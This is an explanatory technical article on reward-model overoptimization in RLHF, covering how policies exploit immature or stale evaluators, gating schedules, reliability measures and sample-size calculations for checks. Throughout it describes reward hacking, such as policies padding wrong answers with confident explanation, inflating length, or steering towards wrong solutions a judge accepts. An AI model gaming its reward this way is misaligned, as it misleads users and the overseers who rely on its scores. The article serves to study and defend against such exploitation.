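# Gating policy optimization on the measured reliability of a learned evaluator

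## How a policy comes to exploit an immature or stale evaluator

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical score for it, and shifts towards outputs that score highly. For some tasks, a program can compute the score, for example by comparing a sum with an answer key. A program can't check in this way whether a summary is good or a reply is tactful, so developers train a second model to do the scoring. The model that learns to produce the outputs is called the policy, and the model that scores them is the evaluator, also called a reward model, judge, verifier or discriminator, depending on the project.

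An evaluator learned from data makes mistakes, and training rewards the policy for any output the evaluator scores too highly. Developers can update both the policy and the evaluator during a run, so they have to decide when to update each one. A schedule is a set of these decisions, and a gate is a rule within it that allows or blocks an update by comparing a measured quantity with a threshold.

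### The training loop

In each turn of the loop, the policy samples several outputs for each prompt in a batch, and the evaluator scores every output. This score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for a trusted judgment (the gold reward) that is too expensive to collect every time. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs with above-average scores for their prompt more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, scales each output's adjustment by its advantage, which is its score minus the mean score for the same prompt, all divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Some other algorithms also train a critic, a model that predicts future reward to steady the updates. A critic is not an evaluator, because it estimates the reward rather than defining it.

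Somebody has to train the evaluator before any of this can run. People usually find it easier to pick the better of two outputs than to put a number on one, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, note in their analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual training data are therefore comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model converts them into scores. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two scores:

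$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R_\phi(x, y_w) - R_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $R_\phi$ the evaluator's score, with $\phi$ standing for its parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the $\phi$ that minimizes

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x, y_w) - R_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

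where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the labelled comparisons. A pair that the evaluator scores equally costs $\log 2$, about 0.69. A pair that it ranks correctly by two points costs about 0.13. So an average loss stuck near 0.69 on held-out pairs is the mark of an evaluator that has learned nothing useful yet.

Most recipes also charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The quantity that the policy maximizes is then

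$$R_{\text{total}}(x, y) = R_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to output $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved. The charge can be very light: Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set $\beta$ to 0.0001.

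### Overoptimization, and a model in place of the human

Overoptimization is training a policy past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Measuring it takes a great many gold judgments, so the standard experiment uses a model in place of people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the gold score as they went, which required only compute.

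The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a two-constant formula fitted the reinforcement learning runs:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The constant $a$ could stay the same for every proxy size, while $b$ shrank as the proxy grew, so the policy could move further before the decline began when the proxy was bigger. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the policy's outputs moving outside the range of the proxy's training data. By their analysis, certain kinds of random error in the scores would have slowed the rise but could not have reversed it.

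"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested a KL penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not change the gold score at any given KL distance from the initial policy. It therefore acted like early stopping, though the paper notes that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

Those were models of the GPT-3 generation, but the pattern has persisted since. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. It also appears when the evaluator is a general language model used as a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, on the research blog gdmalignment, reports that accuracy under such a judge rises, peaks quickly and then drops.

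Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out errors in human labels. The gold model is right by definition, but human labels can differ from what people actually want, and a policy can exploit that difference too. No schedule for updating the evaluator can fix this if the fresh labels carry the same error.

### Two faults with different cures

An evaluator is immature if it misjudges the starting policy's outputs. It is stale if it judges those correctly but misjudges what the policy produces later. In an invented example, a policy's answers are either correct, plainly wrong, or wrong and padded with confident explanation. The gold reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The immature evaluator scores correct answers 0.5 on average and both kinds of wrong answer 0.6. The stale one scores correct answers 0.9, plainly wrong ones 0.1, and padded wrong ones 0.95, because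 its training data included almost no padded wrong answers.

| Evaluator (invented numbers) | Stage of run | Correct | Plain wrong | Padded wrong | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immature | start | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Immature | middle | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Immature | end | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Stale | start | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
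| Stale | middle | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Stale | end | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.89 | 0.30 |

With the immature evaluator, the policy gets worse from the first update, so there is no good point to stop, and the fix is to train the evaluator before updating the policy. With the stale evaluator, the first half of the run improves the policy. Labeling more of the starting policy's outputs would improve the stale evaluator only slowly, because about ten in a thousand are padded answers, compared with about fifty in a thousand at the middle of the run.

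In experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxy evaluators of every size remained immature, performing near chance, until they had roughly 2,000 comparisons to learn from. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score considerably, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies against such evaluators on school mathematics problems. The judges were frozen language models that saw each solution but no reference answer. They accepted many wrong solutions from step 0, so Wang distinguishes exploiting them from overoptimization. When the smaller policy (0.5 billion parameters) trained against a judge of 1.5 billion, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100% in 150 steps, while true accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. A control run that rewarded correct answers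 directly left this policy's accuracy at about 32%, so the training recipe alone does not explain the collapse. The control did not detectably improve the smaller policy, but it improved the larger one by about 5 percentage points, while no judge improved the larger policy by more than 4 points on average.

Wang's strongest judge does not fit neatly into the division between immature and stale evaluators, because it had a moderate fault at the start that grew during training. It accepted about 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and 47% late in training. The judge had not changed, but the policy had moved towards the wrong answers that this judge tends to accept. Measuring the judge only at step 0 would not reveal this increase.

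A reward model becomes stale as the policy it scores changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) notes that the usual procedure fits the reward model to the starting policy's outputs, then applies it to the outputs of a policy that changes with every update. The paper proves that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs would not remove this mismatch. Chaudhari and colleagues add that the labelled outputs are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs. Many scoring functions fit the labelled outputs equally well but disagree on all the others.

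The flaws a policy exploits are often simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the evaluator is a discriminator trained to tell the policy's responses from human demonstrations. When the discriminator was frozen, the mean response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments), moving away from the lengths of the demonstrations. Refitting the discriminator during the run suppressed this shortcut. Making the policy more capable does not seem to prevent exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against one weak verifier. Among the items for which the verifier newly gave credit, the share that did not deserve it rose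 by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

An evaluator does not always become stale as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 of a policy's own samples in each run against an answer key and found that the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. Light optimization pressure may have helped, since in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from in those groups. The number of steps since the evaluator's last refresh is a poor substitute for measuring staleness in a given run.

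### Where a schedule intervenes

The simplest intervention is a warm-up, in which the evaluator trains on the starting policy's outputs before the policy begins training. One of the procedures in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) begins this way, with a strong language model standing in for the expert who grades the outputs. After the warm-up, developers can freeze the evaluator and train only the policy, as Wang did. They can also retrain or adjust the evaluator at fixed intervals to fit the policy's current outputs, as Ye and Benton do every few hundred steps.

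With a triggered pause, a measurement determines when the evaluator is updated. In another of Ye and Benton's procedures, policy training halts every 50 steps for a check on 100 expert grades. If the expert's score has fallen by a standard deviation or more since the last checkpoint, they update the evaluator before resuming. Continuous joint updating goes furthest, changing both models throughout training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every training step using the policy's latest outputs, and *Cooper* (2025) compares a similar form of joint training with a frozen reward model. Joint updating keeps the evaluator current, but the two models may reinforce each other's errors.

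All of these fit into one loop. "Gold labels" below means judgments from people, an answer key or a much stronger model.

```
policy    = starting policy
evaluator = initial evaluator

# WARM-UP: the evaluator trains, the policy holds still
while evaluator is below the entry threshold on held-out policy outputs:
    collect gold labels on fresh policy outputs
    train evaluator on them

for step in 1, 2, 3, ... up to the training budget:
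    outputs = sample from policy
    scores  = evaluator(outputs)
    # RESPONSE-LEVEL GATE (optional)
    discount or drop scores that look unreliable
    update policy towards high scores, less the KL penalty

    # FREEZE: skip everything below except the check, and stop if it fails

    # JOINT UPDATING
    if schedule is joint:
        update evaluator on these outputs

    # REFRESH AT INTERVALS
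    if schedule is interval and step is a multiple of the refresh interval:
        refresh evaluator on current policy outputs

    # TRIGGERED PAUSE (a run-level gate)
    if step is a multiple of the check interval:
        measure policy or evaluator against gold labels
        if the measurement fails:
            hold policy still, or return it to the last good checkpoint
            refresh evaluator and measure again
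            if it still fails: end the run
```

Training returns to an earlier checkpoint because repairing the evaluator does not by itself repair a policy that has already learned to pad or apologise. Ye and Benton check for overoptimization so often because they find it hard to reverse.

The loop has gates at two levels, and papers on "unreliable rewards" may refer to either. A run-level gate determines whether a model continues training. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) uses one that stops a round of policy training early, based on a validation win rate threshold set somewhat above 50%. A response-level gate changes the weight of a single score without stopping the run.

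Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example of the problem a response-level gate addresses. Asked for a brief practical tip, a policy produced four responses. A good short one scored 8.0 and a long, repetitive one scored 20.0, which pulled the group's mean up to 9.0. The good response therefore received a negative advantage (−0.15) and the bad one a large positive advantage (+1.66). Pan and colleagues train the reward model to output a range instead of a single number, and they give less weight to responses with a wide range. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead applies a fixed cutoff to the disagreement between two judges. When their ratings differ by more than a threshold, the response gets the average reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

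Such rules need no new gold labels during the run, but they do not improve the evaluator, and they depend on its errors showing up as uncertainty or disagreement. If two judges both overrate apologies, for example, they will agree with each other, and a rule based on disagreement will miss the error.

### What a fair test has to hold fixed

Most schedules that refresh the evaluator change two other things at the same time, and either could produce the benefit by itself.

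In the iterated procedure that Wolf and colleagues study, every refresh adds new preference labels, so a later evaluator may be better simply because it has learned from more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) estimate the size of this effect in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, they find that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Extra comparisons therefore raise the achievable gain slowly, even if their timing doesn't change. Their theory assumes that someone chooses the pairs to label in advance, without information about the rewards. They leave to future work the case where pairs are chosen after the policy has moved, as in a refresh, so their result doesn't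 show whether well-timed labels help more than early ones.

Gated and ungated runs also differ in how much training the policy receives. A gate that keeps halting the policy keeps it closer to its starting point, where there is less overoptimization. If the gated run looks better than an ungated run at step 1,000, the reduced training may be the only reason. In that case, stopping the ungated run early would have given the same result for less money.

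Each schedule should be judged by whether it reduces exploitation more than extra labels or less training would. The fair comparison for a refresh is a frozen evaluator that received the same total number of labels at the start, for example 4,000 at once instead of 1,000 at each of four points. The fair comparison for a pause is an ungated run stopped at the same KL divergence, or at its own best checkpoint, chosen with as many gold labels as the gate used. Ackermann and colleagues refresh the reward model by reweighting the labels they already have, giving more weight to outputs that the current policy is likely to produce, so any gain over the frozen model cannot come from extra labels.

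## Measuring the evaluator's reliability on the current policy's outputs

A gate must use a measure that falls when the evaluator is no longer fit to train the policy. Developers usually already measure the evaluator's accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with outputs that people or an answer key have ranked. A frozen evaluator's benchmark score stays the same however far the policy moves, so a gate that relied on this score would never trigger. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the evaluator scores only the current policy's outputs on the training prompts. A benchmark built from other prompts and other models' outputs can misstate the evaluator's accuracy on the outputs it scores during training.

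Benchmarks are poor guides even for the easier task of choosing an evaluator before training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges with similar accuracy on three benchmarks by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. In one group of eight strong reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the resulting policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

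Even when measured on the training prompts, an evaluator's accuracy can be a weak predictor of how much the policy improves. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard. They measured each evaluator's accuracy on ranked outputs from the training set itself. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the policy's gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

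Shang and colleagues attribute this to the many ranking errors that do no harm. An output that scores below the policy's current average generally loses probability, so misordering two such outputs matters little. They therefore define a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a misranking as an error when the rejected outputs all score below that average. This measure usually predicted the gain better than plain accuracy did, but it didn't exceed the 0.4 ceiling either.

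### Measures that need gold labels

The measures below all start from outputs freshly sampled from the current policy. The proxy reward is $r$ and the gold reward is $g$.

Pairwise accuracy is the chance that the two rewards put a pair of outputs $y$ and $y'$ for the same prompt in the same order:

$$\text{Acc} = P\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(y) - r(y')) = \operatorname{sign}(g(y) - g(y'))\big]$$

Random guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 0.5 when there are no ties. Ties can be common, so whoever runs the check has to decide beforehand how to count them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that coarse scoring left 67% of pairs tied in a test on 5,000 prompts. Pairwise accuracy also gives small and large misranking errors the same weight.

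When the gold label is either right or wrong, a common measure is AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. In Wang's experiments, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of policy and judge. With so few combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effect of AUC from that of the capability gap between policy and judge. AUC usually pools all prompts, so an evaluator can do well on it partly by telling easy prompts from hard ones. That doesn't help GRPO, which compares outputs for the same prompt with each other. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.3 to every score doesn't change it.

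Calibration error applies to evaluators whose score is meant as a probability. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), sort the $N$ outputs into bins by score, often ten, and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of correct outputs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar r_b - \bar g_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$, and bars denote averages within the bin. An evaluator that gives every output the same score, equal to the average accuracy, has an ECE of zero but gives the policy no training signal. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* therefore also reports the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1), which penalizes a constant guess.

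Advantage correlation is the closest of these measures to what the policy update actually uses. Ye and Benton define it as

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_g A_r \mid x]}{\sigma[A_g \mid x]\;\sigma[A_r \mid x]}\right]$$

where $A_r$ and $A_g$ are an output's proxy and gold scores minus the averages for its prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. They get there by supposing that an update changes each output's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage. The expected gold reward then changes by about $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_g A_r]$, with $\eta$ a small step size, so it should rise when the two advantages agree on the whole. The approximation covers one small step, and in practice a positive correlation does not guarantee a rising gold reward.

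Subtracting the prompt averages lowered the correlation between Landesberg's judge and the reference scores from 0.47 across all outputs to 0.27 within prompts. When used to choose among four outputs, the judge achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. The correlation is undefined for prompts whose outputs all receive the same gold or proxy score, so a check has to leave them out and should report how many there were.

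The simplest measure is the gap between mean proxy and gold reward, $\bar r - \bar g$, with both on the same scale. A gap that widens during a run is the typical sign that judge acceptance is rising without a rise in accuracy. The size of the gap at any one moment is less informative, because GRPO removes any offset common to all outputs for a prompt, and overrated and underrated outputs can cancel out in the average. Wolf and colleagues use a different measure of proxy-gold discrepancy in their work on refreshes.

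### Errors among the highest-scored outputs

An average over random outputs gives the same weight to errors the policy is leaving behind and errors it is heading towards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out how much this matters. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward takes each output's starting probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose gold scores, and proxy scores too, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the starting policy's outputs. The trained policy's expected gold reward is then

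$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,h(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where $h(u)$ is the gold score of an output with proxy score $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight that training gives to that proxy score. Once $\beta$ is small, nearly all the weight falls at the top of the proxy's range.

The formula makes it easy to compare two hypothetical evaluators. One reverses the order of outputs within the best half, the other does so within the worst half, and both order all other pairs correctly. A quarter of random pairs from the starting policy fall inside the reversed half, so both evaluators have a pairwise accuracy of 75% on that policy.

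| $\beta$ | KL divergence reached | Gold reward, best half reversed | Gold reward, worst half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Only the evaluator with errors at the top produces overoptimization, and it can't be identified from the 75% figure. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues' curves show that an evaluator that ranks the top 10% correctly but misgrades the rest comes close to the best achievable result at moderate KL divergence.

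A random sample contains few of the pairs that matter here. If "the top" means the quarter of outputs with the highest proxy scores, only one random pair in sixteen has both outputs there, or 11 pairs out of 176. Because proxy scores are easy to obtain, the evaluator should score a large sample of outputs, and a separate share of the gold labels should be reserved for pairs from the top quarter. The gate should then test accuracy on these pairs as well as overall accuracy.

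### A reward measured throughout a run

Few studies report an evaluator's reliability while a policy trains against it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is the most detailed example. Its evaluator, a 26-billion-parameter model, estimated the probability that the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The developers calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. They checked all 25,600 answers against the answer key but did not use the resulting labels in training.

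A control run used a judge with the same underlying model, prompt and calibration data. The only difference was that this judge took its probability from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

| Measured during training | Calibrated reward | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Mean reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
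| Policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The calibrated reward does better on every row, and its gap stayed within that narrow band for all 100 steps. Yet the policies differed by only 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. For comparison, the untrained policy scored 72.2%, and a policy trained on the answer key scored 76.9%. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* attributes the small difference to the 57% of groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, where a better ranking could not help. In the other groups, the calibrated reward had a modest advantage. When a group had a single correct answer, the calibrated reward ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. Some of the ordinary judge's larger gap probably also cancelled out within groups.

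The same evaluator looked worse in a run restricted to 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. Its average probability was 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17, although its AUROC was still 0.89. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) lists shifts in question difficulty among the changes that degrade reward models. The policy did not appear to exploit this overconfidence, since the share of wrong answers that the evaluator judged correct stayed at 9–10% throughout. A gate with a fixed limit on the gap between average probability and true accuracy might have halted this run unnecessarily. Comparing the gap with its value at the start of the same run avoids this problem. These results come from one seed per run, on mathematics, with an evaluator about fifteen times the size of the policy.

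### How many labels a check needs

Suppose an evaluator starts at 75% pairwise accuracy and the gate should catch a fall to 65%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants a 90% chance of catching a real fall. With $p_0 = 0.75$ and $p_1 = 0.65$, the usual normal approximation gives the number of pairs as

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.433 + 1.282 \times 0.477}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 176$$

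where $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and $z_\beta = 1.282$ are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% and 10% of the time. The check fails if the evaluator orders 122 or fewer of the 176 pairs correctly, which is about 69%.

These numbers are for one check. If a run has 20 independent checks and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of checks, so each of the 20 gets 0.25%. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at or below 5%, even if the checks are not independent. With the correction, $z_\alpha$ rises to 2.807, the number of pairs per check rises to 334, and the failing mark drops to about 68%.

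| Design | Pairs per check |
|---|---|
| One check for a fall from 75% to 65% | 176 |
| The same, with 10% of gold labels wrong | 296 |
| The same, with the 75% itself estimated from an equally large sample | 358 |
| One check for a fall from 75% to 70% | 676 |
| 5 checks for a fall to 65%, corrected | 262 |
| 20 checks for a fall to 65%, corrected | 334 |

Twenty corrected checks require 6,680 labelled pairs and five require 1,310, but with five the policy trains four times as long between checks. Labels are expensive even at small scale. Ye and Benton report that their procedures based on rewriting the judge's prompt used most of their expert grades to track overoptimization and choose between proxy rewards.

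These counts assume that the pairs are independent. Sixteen outputs for one prompt make 120 pairs, but those pairs reuse the same 16 outputs and cover only one prompt. Taking one pair from each of 176 prompts avoids the problem. Ye and Benton, who sample 16 outputs per prompt, account for the dependence by resampling both prompts and outputs when they estimate the uncertainty. They find that a clean measurement of advantage correlation takes on the order of 1,000 samples.

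Published practice can fall well short of this. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose the grader for all its training runs by comparing five candidates with the majority judgment of three frontier models on 40 responses from the starting policy. That may be enough to reject a very poor candidate, but a gate based on 40 pairs would miss a fall in reliability from 75% to 65% more than half the time.

A larger sample does not correct for a poor gold standard. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) scored the same outputs with two held-out judges from different model families, either of which could plausibly stand in for true quality. The rank correlation between the judges was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, an evaluator's apparent reliability would therefore depend heavily on which judge the developer had chosen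 as the gold standard.

### Warning signals without gold labels

Gold labels are the costly part of every check, so a signal computed from the evaluator alone would be very convenient. One candidate is disagreement within an ensemble. The developer trains $K$ evaluators and takes the standard deviation of their scores for each output, as in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026):

$$\hat u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

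The idea is that a policy will find outputs that fool some members and not others, which raises $\hat u$. *Pessimism's Paradox* correlates this signal with the damage from reward hacking during training. This is weak support for a gate, because any two quantities that rise during a run will correlate.

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all members share, such as a common taste for apologies, and Afrin and Shihab put this into a formula. Split each member's error into a part $c$ that all members share and an independent part $u_k$ of its own. Then

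$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean score}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_k)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{K-1}{K}\operatorname{Var}(u_k)$$

where $D$ is the average squared deviation of the members from their mean. The shared part $c$ does not appear in $D$ at all. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other statistic of the members' scores can do better without extra assumptions. Raise an output's true quality by some amount and lower every member's error by the same amount, and all the scores stay as they were. Shared error is common in practice: in their audit, a panel of four judges was worth about 1.5 independent ones.

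Direct tests have also found uncertainty to be a poor guide to error. Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving's finding that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Ye and Benton tried a simpler method, in which one judge graded each output ten times and an expert reviewed the outputs whose grades varied most. After being corrected with those reviews, the judge agreed with the expert no better than one corrected on randomly chosen outputs.

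The distribution of scores is even easier to monitor, but it only shows whether the policy is still learning much from the evaluator. Earlier theory that Shang and colleagues build on shows that a policy learns slowly when the evaluator's scores vary little across the policy's outputs. Low variance within groups therefore indicates that learning has slowed, but not why, because groups of identical high scores result both when a policy has mastered the task and when it has learned to fool the evaluator every time.

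Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look inside the reward model instead. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it. Training rewards the vector for predicting human preferences and penalizes it for carrying any other information about the response. They then measure how far the policy's responses have moved in the space of these vectors:

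1. Encode a set of the starting policy's responses, and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their vectors.
2. Encode the current policy's responses, and for each vector $s$ compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$, which counts a move as larger in directions where the starting responses hardly varied.
3. Convert $d^2$ to a p-value with the chi-squared distribution, which assumes that the starting vectors are roughly Gaussian.
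4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below, say, 0.01. Miao and colleagues call this share the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

If the Gaussian assumption holds, about 1% of the starting policy's responses will count as outliers, which gives MOP a natural baseline. In runs with four language models, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply when the policy was trained against a standard reward model. Across 15 datasets, the paper reports that the responses GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further out than the others. Plain Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not clearly separate the two groups.

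This is the best evidence for any of the label-free signals, but it does not show that MOP tracks gold reward, because Miao and colleagues had no gold scores. They used GPT-4 to look for known patterns such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that miss the question, so the labels could have missed a new kind of exploit. The method also depends on InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's hidden space were scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking. Distance measures novelty, so a policy that improves by writing in a new way could also raise MOP. A jump in MOP is a good reason to run the next labelled check early, but labelled checks are still needed when MOP is low.

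## Warming up the evaluator before the policy moves

Developers planning a warm-up must decide how long to freeze the policy, whose outputs to label, and whether to end the warm-up after a fixed number of steps or when a measurement stabilizes.

The warm-up often lasts a fixed number of steps, usually a small one. *RewardVerse* (2026) trains a model to compare videos. The model first learns to score with a fixed rubric, in one pass over 480 labelled pairs (about 60 steps), and then starts learning to write rubrics as well. VARL, which trains a discriminator alongside the policy, warms up the discriminator for 20 steps.

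It makes sense to label the starting policy's outputs, because the evaluator will score those first, but an evaluator trained only on them can become less accurate as the policy changes. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an agent whose reward predictor was trained only on comparisons collected at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong without trying to score any.

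Most experiments on warm-ups train a critic, not an evaluator, so their results carry over only in part.

### Delayed updates in actor-critic learning

The principle is older than language-model training. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) studied simulated robots whose policy moves towards the actions the critic values most. If the critic overrates an action, the policy takes it more often. The critic also bases each estimate on its earlier estimates, so the error can grow.

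In one test, Fujimoto and colleagues varied how quickly the critic's training targets changed. With the policy held fixed, the critic's estimates converged to similar values at every speed. When the policy trained on the critic at the same time, the fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge. They therefore propose delaying policy updates until the critic's error is as small as possible.

Their algorithm, TD3, doesn't measure that error. Throughout the run, it updates the policy once for every two critic updates. They expected a longer delay to reduce the error further but leave the policy with too little training. In an ablation, they removed only the delay, with ten runs per task. The delay raised the average return from 2,407 to 3,305 on one robot and from 3,754 to 4,185 on another, and slightly lowered it on the other two.

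An evaluator's errors mislead the policy just as a critic's do, but a longer warmup alone won't correct them. A critic learns from the reward, which every new output receives, so extending its warmup only takes more compute. Because the evaluator defines the reward, it needs gold labels for new outputs before it can learn from them.

A critic's errors can also be less harmful. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the algorithm behind most critic studies on language models. In its simplest form, the advantage of a token is $G - V(s)$, where $G$ is the final reward and $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction from the text so far, $s$. The prediction doesn't depend on the next token $a$, so its contribution to the average update is zero:

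$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[V(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = V(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = V(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A bad critic of this kind adds noise, which can still ruin a run, but it doesn't change the policy's objective. An evaluator's error depends on the output, so it generally doesn't cancel out, and averaging over more samples only pushes the policy more consistently towards overrated outputs.

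### Pretraining the critic for long reasoning

PPO usually runs in a form where the cancellation is incomplete. It computes the advantage of the token at position $t$ as

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\big(r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, zero until the last token, and $T$ is the output's length. A $\lambda$ below 1, often 0.95, reduces noise but lets the critic's errors bias the update.

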